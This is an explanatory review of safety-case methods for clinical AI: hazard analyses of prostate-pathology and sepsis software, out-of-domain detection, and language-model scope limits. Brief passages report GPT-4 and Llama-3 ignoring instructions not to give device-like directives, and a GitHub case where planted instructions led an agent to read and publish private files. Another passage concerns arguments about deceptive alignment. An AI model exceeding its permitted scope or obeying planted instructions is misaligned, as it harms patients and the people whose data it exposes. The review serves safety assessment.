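*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Paige Prostate Suite as installed at one of three NHS trusts taking part in a study of the software. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige. The software classifies each digitised slide of biopsy tissue as benign or suspicious. On a suspicious slide, it marks the single spot most likely to contain cancer and provides a map that fades out the tissue it classifies as benign. A second module estimates the tumour's size and its Gleason score, which grades how aggressive the cancer looks.

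The team first mapped the workflow from biopsy to diagnosis. Pathologists can click an "AI button" to see the software's output while they read a slide, and they make the final diagnosis. Specialists in clinical care, machine learning and safety then applied SHARD to this workflow. They decided that "early" had no practical meaning here, and the other four guide words produced eight hazards:

| Hazard | Guide word | Probability | Severity | Risk |
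|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: software misses cancer on a slide | Omission | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H2: software flags a benign slide | Commission | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H3: slide has cancer, but the marker is on benign tissue | Incorrect | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| H4: map shows only part of the tumour | Incorrect | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H5: map shows the tumour and some benign tissue | Incorrect | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
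| H6: map shows only benign tissue | Incorrect | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H7: Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Incorrect | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| H8: output is late | Late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The team based these ratings on its experience with the software and had no data on how often each hazard occurred. Its scale defined "low" as unlikely or rare and "medium" as something that can happen but not frequently. A matrix combined probability with severity, and any "major" risk would have required further controls. No hazard reached that level, but H1 or H2 would have if the team had rated its probability medium. The team considered H2 more likely than H1 because Paige designed the software to avoid missing cancers, even if that meant more false alarms. The team also saw H2 occur during the deployment. Another team could reasonably have rated H2's probability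 "medium" and concluded that the software needed more controls.

The probabilities are for software errors, not harm, so they do not assume that pathologists catch those errors. But the severity ratings do depend on how pathologists work. The team rated late output as negligible because pathologists can work without the software, and a misplaced marker as negligible because they rarely rely on the marker alone.

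#### From a slide to a patient

An error on one slide does not necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis. At this hospital, clinicians take samples from several parts of the prostate, and the laboratory cuts three sections from each and places them on two slides. The pathologist assesses each sample and combines the results into a diagnosis for the whole case. If the software misses cancer on one slide but correctly flags others, the patient will probably still receive the right diagnosis. False alarms can also be harmless. In one case, the software flagged a benign slide from a patient's fifth sample, but the patient had cancer in the third. Errors are serious when the software is wrong about the whole case and the pathologist makes the same mistake.

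This protection is weakest for small tumours, because if a tumour appears on only one slide, no other slide can reveal it. Jia and colleagues cite earlier research on another prostate cancer detection model, in which the cancers it missed were small and consisted of only a few glands.

#### A hazard from the hospital's own privacy rule

The hospital did not want Paige's software to have direct access to patient identities, so the hospital's own systems removed the identifying details before sending each slide and matched the results to the patient afterwards. With help from the pathology department's IT manager, the team applied SHARD again, to the technical workflow. Using the guideword "Incorrect", they now found that the slide images might not match the patient. This could cause either H1 or H2, even if the software had classified every slide correctly.

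The control is "contextual launch", in which the laboratory's information system creates a unique link for each patient and the pathologist opens the results through it. Jia and colleagues did not lower the risk ratings for H1 and H2, because they judged that this extra control only offset the risk that removing the identities had created. The other two trusts had connected the software differently, so this part of the analysis would not transfer to them.

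The team also compared its list with Paige's hazard log from development. Four of the eight hazards, H4 to H7, were more precise versions of one general entry about wrong measurement or grading. The comparison supports the claim that the local analysis made broad hazards more specific and found a cause of error that depended on one hospital's IT. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that deployment created hazards nobody could have identified during development.

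#### The bow-tie diagram and the final argument

A bow-tie diagram shows a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the event less likely, and controls on the right limit the harm. If all the controls are on the right, the team should look for ways to prevent the event.

Jia and colleagues drew a diagram for H3, the misplaced marker. In an earlier study, before the software had a tissue map, a pathologist correctly identified cancer on a slide but changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing the marker on benign tissue. The map is now a control on the right of the diagram because it shows the other suspicious areas. The team said it would have to raise the severity rating if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the tissue.

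The final argument, in GSN, has three levels:

- The top goal is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deploying the software in this hospital.
- Four sub-goals cover missed cancers (H1), false alarms (H2), errors of detail (H3 to H7) and late output (H8).
- Below these, five goals name the controls for each cause. For example, the goal that contextual launch controls mismatches supports the sub-goals for both H1 and H2.

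All five lowest-level goals carry the GSN symbol for an undeveloped claim. The supporting evidence was to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's safety team. The published argument therefore sets out what evidence the hospital needs but does not show that the software was acceptably safe.

### The AI Clinician for sepsis

The AI Clinician learned to recommend treatments through reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the greatest reward over time. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that developers trained the system on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. The system suggests treatment for each four-hour block based on which of 750 states the patient is in.

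Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used AMLAS to examine its safety. Doctors do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, and no good simulator existed for exploring its limits. The researchers therefore used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, each involving too much or too little fluid or vasopressor. They then counted how often clinicians had made these decisions in past cases where the conditions applied:

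| Hazardous decision | Condition of the patient | How often clinicians did this |
|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | Low blood pressure | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B: maximum vasopressor | High blood pressure | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C: no fluid | Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| D: maximum fluid | Normal blood pressure, but signs of excess fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

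The main analysis defined low blood pressure as a mean arterial pressure below about 55 mm Hg and high as above 95. There are no agreed cut-offs, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. Clinicians made at least one of the four decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the data. The original AI Clinician recommended at least one at 20,079 points, about 7% fewer. It did better than clinicians on A, B and D, but the difference on C was not statistically significant.

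The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The researchers then added a 30-point penalty for each decision that met one of the four definitions and retrained the model. They had found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change its behaviour. Hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, or 12% below the clinicians' total. The model's estimated value, a score based on the same reward system, fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians.

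These results show that a team can turn clinical hazards into training constraints, but the improvement was modest. At most 158,028 points in the data met the conditions for any of the hazards, so the retrained model still made a hazardous recommendation at roughly one in eight of them. Because a penalty discourages a decision without ruling it out, a requirement that the system "shall not" recommend the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure would need a separate check on the output. The researchers also counted the remaining hazardous recommendations in the training data, using the same definitions they had penalised, and did not assess patient outcomes.

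The comparison with clinicians is even less reliable. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the central difficulty with such data is that records do not fully capture why the sickest patients receive different treatment. Some of the "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate. Doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages, and the data probably included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. Festor and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

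#### What has followed

The AI Clinician has been slow to reach bedside testing. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a study in which off-duty doctors reviewed the system's output on batches of patient data, with no effect on care. The next study would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. A 2026 copy of its registry entry, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the study as not yet enrolling.

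In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors act as a safeguard in a simulated ward. The 38 doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the result does not measure how often the AI Clinician makes unsafe ones.

Other work has found problems outside the four hazards. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review, describes an assessment of whether the AI Clinician could move from intensive care to emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients there had complete data by the sixth hour, so the system would often have lacked the information it needs.

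The four-hour blocks may be a hazard in themselves. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied intensive care patients receiving insulin. When they grouped the records into fixed blocks, more than 70% of the dose changes that staff had made in response to a glucose reading appeared to come before that reading. They then trained models on data from simulated patients with diabetes. Every model trained on four-hour blocks performed worse than the simulated clinician that had generated the data. Standard retrospective tests on the grouped data failed to reveal this and predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. The effect in sepsis could be different, but a hazard analysis that covers only doses would not detect a fault in how developers prepare the data.

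### An STPA of computer-aided diagnosis

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to the relationship between a clinician and diagnostic software. The analysis starts with four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, inaccurate diagnosis, and loss of the clinician's trust. The hazards that could lead to these losses include the clinician relying too heavily on the software, rejecting its advice too readily, and receiving unclear explanations.

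In their control structure, the clinician runs the software, asks for clarification, verifies the output and makes the final diagnosis. The software provides a diagnosis, and a separate module explains it. The researchers examined the control actions and found 12 ways they could be unsafe. In one, the clinician does not adequately check the diagnosis, and in another, the module gives an incomplete explanation. They then described 22 scenarios that could cause these unsafe actions. For example, the clinician might misread a technically correct explanation because it does not fit the way they think about the case.

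From this analysis they derived six design guidelines:

- make explanations clear
- show the system's status and reliability
- let clinicians request more explanation
- encourage appropriate trust
- point out conflicts between explanations
- limit mental workload

Each guideline refers to particular unsafe actions, so a designer can see why it is there. The researchers also built a prototype interface that follows the guidelines. It shows the software's confidence and a score for how well different explanation methods agree, and it prompts the clinician to reflect.

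Hagiwara and colleagues tested only the agreement score, using 40 images of moles and melanomas and no clinicians. Two methods that highlight the most influential parts of an image had an average overlap of just 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two methods based on visual concepts agreed more closely, with an average similarity of 0.70. The researchers treat a score of 0.4 or less as a sign of possible danger. The average and variance they report imply that the image-highlighting methods would trigger a warning for most of the 40 images, and clinicians might soon ignore a warning that frequent. The evaluation did not establish whether the software was more likely to be wrong when its explanations disagreed, and the researchers acknowledge that disagreement does not necessarily mean a wrong diagnosis. The guidelines are reasonable design proposals, but there is no evidence yet that they make diagnosis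 safer.

### What guide words and STPA each find

Hagiwara and colleagues rate HAZOP and SHARD as "moderate" and STPA as "explicit" in how directly they model human-AI interaction. These ratings are their own judgement, not the result of a head-to-head test. The Paige and computer-aided diagnosis studies allow only a rough comparison, because their systems and research questions differed.

The SHARD analysis identified specific faults in the software's output and, when the team applied it to the IT, the possibility of mixing up patients. It treated the pathologist mainly as a control. Jia and colleagues recognised that pathologists might come to trust the software too much, but left this for future work. The STPA study included over-reliance in its first list of hazards, but it excluded data quality, algorithm failures and imaging equipment, so it could not have found the Paige mismatch.

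Much of this difference comes from where each team drew its boundary. A SHARD team could apply the guide word "incorrect" to the diagnosis the pathologist sends to the patient's doctor, and would then have to ask whether the software had misled the pathologist. An STPA team could include the laboratory's information system in its control structure. Still, each method makes some questions easier to ask. With guide words, a team checks every output in turn, which suits software with many separate outputs. STPA requires the team to ask what each person knows when making a decision, which helps reveal missing feedback. A hospital with enough time could use SHARD on the data flows and STPA on the decisions that depend on them.

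In a fair test, separate teams of similar experience would analyse the same system, each using a different method, and their lists would later be compared with the hazards that appeared in use. Counting hazards would not be enough, because one team might divide a single problem into five entries, as the Paige team did with "incorrect".

### Nothing proves that the list is complete

As with operating scenarios, SACE makes the strong claim that the team has identified all hazardous scenarios. To support it, Hawkins and colleagues suggest an independent review by a suitably qualified person, or further analysis such as simulation. These checks can find omissions but can't show that none remain. Hagiwara and colleagues accept that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but say in the same sentence that their method covers "the full space" of relevant interaction failures. They give no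 evidence for this claim.

Every method is limited by its description of the system. SHARD covers only the flows that someone has drawn, and STPA covers only the control actions in the diagram. The Paige team found the mismatch because it had mapped the step that removed patients' identities. In the sepsis study, the available data limited the choice of hazards. Festor and colleagues name several that they left out, including rapid infusions of fluid for patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* refers to five hazard scenarios in this project, but the published paper refers to four.

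A second team can help estimate roughly how many hazards are still unfound. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another, working separately, finds 15, including 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If the second team also found 60% of all the hazards, the total would be about 25. The two teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain. This assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. In practice, both teams are likely to miss the same obscure hazards, so more than two probably remain.

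A safety case can make the more modest and checkable claim that named people searched a stated part of the service for hazards using a stated method, and that an independent team then found few more. It should list what the search excluded, such as over-reliance in the Paige analysis or data faults in the STPA study. After installation, the hospital can record every hazard that the analysis did not list. If new ones keep appearing, the team should reopen the analysis.

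## Keeping a system safe outside the context it was designed for

Some unlisted hazards arise because a system runs in conditions its developers never assessed. SACE addresses this in stage 7, which supports the claim that the system remains sufficiently safe outside its operating context. Hawkins and colleagues describe several ways a system can leave its operational domain model while still acting autonomously. Conditions may change without warning, as when a flash flood covers the road ahead of a self-driving car. The boundary may be vague, so a farm robot cleared for rain but not snow has no clear rule for sleet. Or the system may detect the boundary correctly but have nobody to hand control to.

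The argument for stage 7 rests on three claims:

- The system detects when it is leaving its domain.
- Outside the domain, it follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe.
- It stays safe during every transition across the boundary.

For the second claim, the team analyses the hazards it can foresee outside the domain and defines a minimum risk strategy, which is what the system must do to limit harm there.

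### Four states and the transitions between them

At any moment the system is either acting autonomously or not, and either inside its domain or outside it. This gives four states. Most changes between them should be safe, such as a return to the domain or a person taking over in good time. The dangerous ones fall into three groups, shown here with examples from the invented cataract-call agent:

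| Transition | Why it is dangerous | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system leaves the domain and keeps acting autonomously | Nobody has shown that it is safe there | A daughter takes the phone from her mother and the agent carries on |
| The system stops acting autonomously, inside or outside the domain | A person may not take over in time | The agent transfers an urgent call and no nurse picks up |
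| The system starts acting autonomously outside the domain | This should never happen, so it indicates a fault | A scheduling error sends an automated call to a patient whom the clinic had reserved for a nurse |

The last example would not appear in any test of the agent's conversations, because the fault lies in the booking software.

### Recognising the boundary

Hawkins and colleagues regard perfect recognition of the boundary as impossible. They ask the team to consider at least four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering the domain. Recognition can fail in three ways in each case:

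- Timing: the system recognises the boundary too early or too late.
- Accuracy: it reports a boundary that isn't there, or misses one that is.
- Hysteresis: it keeps its previous verdict for too long or not long enough.

The team therefore has 12 combinations to check. In one of the guidance's examples, a ship can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough. If the ship recognises a narrowing channel too late, the software keeps steering where it may not be safe. If it recognises a widening channel too early, the software retakes control while the channel is still too narrow. When the width hovers around the limit, control may pass back and forth between the software and the crew. Hawkins and colleagues suggest biasing the system towards early recognition and, if rapid switching is likely, treating it as outside the domain for a minimum period.

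Sometimes the system cannot measure the boundary directly and needs a proxy. For example, a car with a limit on rainfall may have only its wiper sensor to measure rain. It can then treat the wipers' switch to their fast setting as the limit, provided that they switch in lighter rain than the actual limit. A safety margin works similarly. A drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h might use a single, stricter limit of 12 km/h.

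The guidance also gives a medical example of software that detects tumours in scans, but only for patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85, because of gaps in its training data. A check that the patient is between 40 and 85 would wrongly admit everyone from 46 to 64. Testing the software on patients aged 39 and 86 would not reveal the mistake.

If the hospital's record gives only the year of birth, subtracting it from the current year can overstate the patient's age by one, so the software needs a margin at each end. It should accept differences of 41 to 45 and 66 to 85, which excludes some eligible patients. If the hospital strips identifying details from its images, as in the Paige deployment, the software may receive no age and should then treat the scan as outside its domain. The minimum risk strategy could be to withhold the result and send the scan to a radiologist. The display must then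 make clear that the software did not analyse the scan, or the radiologist may take the absence of a mark to mean that the software found nothing.

### Two telephone calls that leave the domain

For some systems, the safest response is to go back inside the domain. A submersible that sinks too deep can rise again. The cataract agent has no equivalent when a patient mentions chest pain, so the clinic has to define what happens next. It could write the following rules for chest pain and for a call that a relative answers:

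| | Patient reports chest pain | Relative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rule | If the patient mentions chest pain, collapse or trouble breathing at any point, then the agent shall treat the call as an emergency | If the speaker does not confirm that they are the patient, or refers to the patient as someone else, then the agent shall treat the call as outside its domain |
| Likely failure | The agent asks about pain, the patient says "a bit, in my chest", and the agent records eye pain | The daughter gives her mother's details and answers as "I" throughout |
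| Minimum risk strategy | Stop the questions, tell the patient in fixed words to call 999, alert a nurse immediately, and end the call to free the line | Stop the questions, mark every symptom code as unclear, and ask a nurse to call the patient with an interpreter |

The chest pain call satisfies all eight rows of the clinic's domain model. The patient had the right operation, speaks English and hears well, and a nurse is on duty. Only the subject of the conversation is outside the domain, so the model needs a ninth row for it. The usual route to the nurse is also too slow, since she may not read the summary until the end of the next working day. Hysteresis also applies here, so the agent must not go back to asking about floaters if the patient adds that the pain has gone.

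In the other call, the identity check gives little protection, because the daughter knows her mother's name and date of birth. Asking whether the speaker is the patient will catch relatives who are trying to help and have no reason to hide who they are. Listening for "she" or "Mum" will catch others, but will also produce false alarms when a patient talks about someone else. Once the agent detects a relative, it has to correct the codes it has already recorded.

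Both strategies depend on a nurse. Handing control to a person is often reasonable, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that the person needs time to understand the situation. They cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. The clinic therefore needs a fallback for when no nurse responds. It should also ask patients whether they accept the remaining risk, because patients bear that risk while the developers and the clinic judge whether it is tolerable.

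Rare emergencies matter when a system handles many calls. AI Engineer (2026), a write-up of a conference talk by Dora's maker, reports about 200,000 UK clinical calls across 20 hospitals. At that volume, an emergency that arises in one call in 10,000 would have come up about 20 times.

### How well software detects unfamiliar images

Some limits on a system's intended use, such as the patient's age and type of operation, can usually be checked against the patient's record. Others can be checked only from the input itself, for example when a scan shows a disease that was absent from the training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects those that score above a threshold.

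A common error measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) gives this definition. Lower scores are better, and a detector that can't tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones scores about 95%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for reinforcement learning, also includes this baseline.

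*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. All the detectors can be added to a finished classifier without retraining it. The paper ranked them on "near" cases, which are harder to detect because they resemble the familiar images. One such case was a brain scan showing stroke damage, when the classifier had learned only to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing.

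The best detector accepted 12% of near cases on average and the second best 49%. Eighteen of the 24 detectors accepted more than three quarters of them. A simple detector that relied on the classifier's own confidence accepted 92%, hardly better than guessing, because classifiers can be more confident when they are wrong. One classifier that identified surgical instruments gave the label "grasper" an average probability of 79% on familiar images, but 94% when it applied the label to images from a different kind of operation with robotic instruments.

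Even the 12% is less reassuring than it looks. The best detector uses early layers of the network, which respond to basic features such as edges and colours, so it detects a different scanner or stain well. It performed much worse when the scanner and laboratory were the same and only the type of cell had changed. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned the detectors on examples from the same unfamiliar datasets, which a hospital could not do for an input it had not foreseen.

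Later work has not removed the problem. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a method for medical images, but it still accepted 38% of unfamiliar images in a test on colorectal tissue, and 56% and 74% in two tests on skin images. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy, but on only 100 images, and the 50 unfamiliar ones were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. This is evidence that the software can catch someone uploading the wrong file. The test did not include brain CT scans or damaged MRI images, which would be harder to reject.

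Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 scans, 100 of them outside the domain, with a detector that performs like the second best in OpenMIBOOD. It would catch 51 of the 100 and miss 49. It would also reject 495 of the 9,900 suitable scans. Only about one rejection in 11 would be correct, so staff might soon start overriding the detector.

A detector that flags unfamiliar images can also miss images outside the software's domain. For example, it may not flag a scan of a 55-year-old, even though the tumour software must not be used at that age. A hospital should check the patient's record for facts such as age, and use a detector only for what the record cannot show.

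### Language models that go beyond their stated purpose

For language models, the boundary is often a written instruction. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested how well such an instruction works. Under FDA guidance, software for clinicians counts as a medical device if it gives a specific directive on diagnosis or treatment, or advises on a time-critical emergency. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were not authorised as devices and must not give such directives. They then asked each model about preventive care and about an emergency in five clinical settings, and finally pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. They repeated each set of requests five times.

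Every final answer on preventive care stayed within the rules. The other requests often produced device-like advice, even when the instruction included 48 examples from the FDA's guidance:

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, rules and examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, rules and examples | 68% | 76% |

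Each percentage comes from only 25 replies, and the models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models would do this. Weissman and colleagues also acknowledge that other ways of prompting might have worked better. The study does show that a developer has to test whether a model follows an instruction.

Breaking the rule may have been safe. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, and much of it was ordinary first aid, such as calling an ambulance. But their table lists Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose, which is hard to reconcile with that judgement. A model that followed the rule strictly might have withheld urgent advice during a cardiac arrest. The cataract agent has the same difficulty. Its instruction to call 999 is a specific directive in an emergency, so its minimum risk strategy is itself a medical function that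 needs evidence.

TORTUS is an AI scribe, already in routine use, that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. The company tested it for "scope drift", meaning content that the consultation did not support and that could influence a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. The testing was part of a programme run by the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) states that about 39% of real-world notes contained out-of-scope content without active safeguards, and 20% with them.

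The company's own account, in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), gives figures per chunk of text instead of per note. One safeguard, which checks each statement against the transcript, reduced drift from 2.9% of chunks to 1.3%. The two sets of figures are consistent if a typical note has about 17 chunks, which illustrates how a small error rate per statement can affect a large share of documents. A second safeguard blocks instructions that conflict with the product's purpose. It worked in tests with many deliberate manipulation attempts but made little difference in real use, probably because clinicians rarely try to manipulate the scribe.

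### Why free text makes the boundary harder to state

A tumour detector's domain has a limited number of dimensions, such as age, scanner and body part, and software can check many of them before it analyses the scan. A general-purpose language model receives every subject through the same input. "It feels tight" may describe an eye or a chest, and only the rest of the conversation shows which. The team cannot list every sentence that is outside the domain, and a sentence can be inside it for one patient and outside it for another. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants saw a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps as lifestyle advice for most people but thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

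Device regulation assumes a narrower product than a general-purpose language model. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a model's general capabilities conflict with the risk management that European device law requires, even after a developer has adapted the model to a specific medical task. People may also use a product for something other than its stated purpose. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, actually includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should regulate it as a device.

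Disclaimers do little to keep a system safe outside the context it was designed for, because they do not stop the model from answering. They have also become rare. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' medical answers in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025.

### Narrowing the scope or assuring the refusals

One answer is to limit what the system can do through its design as well as its instructions. Dora's rule-based English version, for example, asks about a fixed set of symptoms. The cataract agent could likewise be limited to reading out passages from the approved leaflet. With fewer possible outputs, there is less to test. However, the workshop participants pointed out that if a regulated product refuses too much, people may turn to general-purpose models that have no such limits. Restricting the outputs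 also doesn't limit what patients say. A patient can still report chest pain to a rule-based system, which may be less able to recognise it.

The other approach is to treat refusal and escalation as safety functions with their own hazards, requirements and tests. Ufonia appears to do some of this. According to AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test*, its evaluation method, ASTRID, assesses whether Dora refuses inappropriate questions separately from whether its answers are faithful to their sources. For regulation, Weissman and colleagues suggest an authorisation for "generalized" decision support that is not tied to one medical use, but they say the best way to assess safety across such a broad scope is unknown.

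For the cataract agent, the second answer is necessary even if the clinic adopts the first. The clinic can limit the agent to five symptoms and one leaflet, but it still has to show that the agent recognises an emergency and responds correctly. To claim with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than one emergency in 100, the clinic would need to test it on about 300 realistic emergency calls without a single miss. The TORTUS result suggests basing those calls on how patients really describe their symptoms, including vague and half-finished remarks, rather than on attempts to confuse the agent. The clinic would also have to test ordinary calls, because with every false alarm the agent tells someone who may be well to call an ambulance.

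## Methods proposed for language-model agents

The cataract agent asks about a fixed list of symptoms and leaves the decision to a conventional program and a nurse. Developers are now building language-model agents with more freedom. Such an agent might look up a patient's surgical record, choose its own questions, book an appointment and write to the patient's doctor, with each step depending on the last. Five features of these agents make a safety case harder to write:

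- Free-text input. Patients leave out facts that matter. Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, give the example of a woman who is six months pregnant and asks whether she can take aspirin. Doctors recommend low doses for some women at high risk of pre-eclampsia, so the right answer depends on a history she has not given.
- Variable output. Small changes to a prompt can change the answer. AI Engineer cites research in which reformatting the examples in a prompt, without altering their meaning, shifted the accuracy of one older model by up to 76 percentage points. A test result therefore applies only to the exact prompt that the developer tested.
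- Tool calls. Two permitted actions can be harmful in combination. In a case on the software platform GitHub, planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents.
- Several steps. An early mistake becomes the input to later steps. If each of ten steps is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole task is correct only about 90% of the time.
- A base model that someone else controls. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a supplier may update a model without notice. The hospital's evidence then describes a system it no longer runs.

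### Starting from the model or from its use

Researchers have proposed two starting points for a safety case under these conditions. A capability-based argument starts from the model. Evaluators name a severe harm, such as a major cyberattack, work out which capabilities a model would need to cause it, and test whether the model has them. If the model fails even when they try hard to make it succeed, they conclude that it cannot cause the harm. This approach comes from work on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Its major advantage is that one argument can cover every use of the model, including uses unknown to its developer.

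A deployment-based argument starts from one use in one setting. The team identifies what could go wrong there and shows how it controls each hazard, as in the Paige prostate analysis. The argument can address ordinary errors as well as catastrophes, but it applies only to that use in that setting, so another hospital may have to redo much of it.

These arguments suit different dangers. Capability tests are used to detect models capable enough to be dangerous, whereas a model misses a symptom because it lacks capability.

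Limits on capability can still be useful in a clinic if they come from the system's design. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits imposed by external controls from those that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as a trained tendency to refuse. A clinic can inspect the software to confirm that an agent has no tool for changing prescriptions, but it can only test the agent's refusals on a sample of requests.

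#### The 2026 critique and a reply

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises frontier safety cases from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. The researchers who introduced frontier safety cases justified them partly by citing the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if frontier safety cases omit the techniques those industries rely on.

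One criticism of frontier safety cases is that they tend to concentrate on the decision to release a model, and argue that it is safe because tests did not reveal dangerous behaviour. In aviation, testing is only one part of the argument, which also covers the engineering decisions that made the aircraft safe. The equivalent for a model would include choices about its training data, its design and how the developer manages it after release.

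They also question which harms count. One influential framework defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This definition leaves out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that tells users what they want to hear. It also makes it unclear when a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard.

Feakins and colleagues used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw a safety argument for a frontier model. It addresses two hazardous events, the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and the model hiding aims that differ from its developers' (deceptive alignment). The argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It cites published research but is an illustration, not a case for a particular model. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established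 standards from which other industries derive safety requirements. They also note that multiplying probability by severity breaks down if even a tiny chance of human extinction counts as infinitely severe.

The best reply from the capability side is that a traditional safety case requires a full list of hazards before operation, which the developer of a general model cannot provide. Lee and colleagues make this point, though not in response to the critique. People discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it after training, so on this view capability tests are a way of finding hazards, and a developer who waited for a complete list would never finish. Feakins and colleagues themselves accept that the tests are rigorous and could form an important part of a safety evaluation.

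This reply explains why frontier developers test for specific abilities, but it doesn't justify leaving out the rest of the system's life cycle. A developer can record why it removed certain training data even if it cannot list every hazard. The reply also applies less to a hospital, which knows what it wants the agent to do and can study the patients and staff involved. A clinic should therefore start from the intended use and use the supplier's capability evidence to support the general-purpose model part of a BIG argument.

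### Reusable templates

Lee and colleagues offer templates for teams with little experience writing safety cases. They classified the claims, arguments and evidence in 112 studies, mostly about AI. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment. Many claimed that a system was "no worse than" some alternative without establishing whether anyone had shown the alternative to be safe.

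The templates lead to four argument patterns, for hazards discovered through testing, for tasks with no agreed right answer, for systems that keep changing, and for decisions based on numerical thresholds. The pattern for tasks with no agreed right answer works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a comparator, such as the existing human process, and justify the choice.
2. Choose measures that do not require a correct answer, such as agreement with experts or consistency when someone rewords the question.
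3. Decide how much worse than the comparator the new system may be. This margin is written δ.
4. Run both on equivalent cases and calculate the difference in risk, R(new) − R(comparator).
5. Accept the claim only if the difference is no greater than δ at the stated level of confidence.

The Australian researchers' worked example comes from a government pilot in evaluating tenders, the bids that suppliers submit for public contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently, but in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, the two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-AI pair 2.8%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the new process was no worse, and that its inconsistency was below a 5% limit with 95% confidence.

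The example shows how the pattern works, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks. Step 5 requires a limit on the difference between the two processes, which the example reports as −0.2 percentage points, but the example applies its 5% limit to the new system's own rate of 2.8%. If that rate is the share of bids on which the reviewers disagreed, it represents about six bids, and the 95% confidence interval would be about 1% to 6%, which includes the limit. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't establish accuracy, because both can make the same mistake.

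Agreement would be an even worse measure for Dora, the cataract agent. In the Dutch study, Dora flagged 51 of 87 patients and clinicians flagged only one, so they could have agreed on at most 37 patients. Dora would have failed a test of agreement largely because it was cautious. A clinic would do better to compare how many real problems the agent and the nurses each miss. It could use eye examinations to establish some of the right answers.

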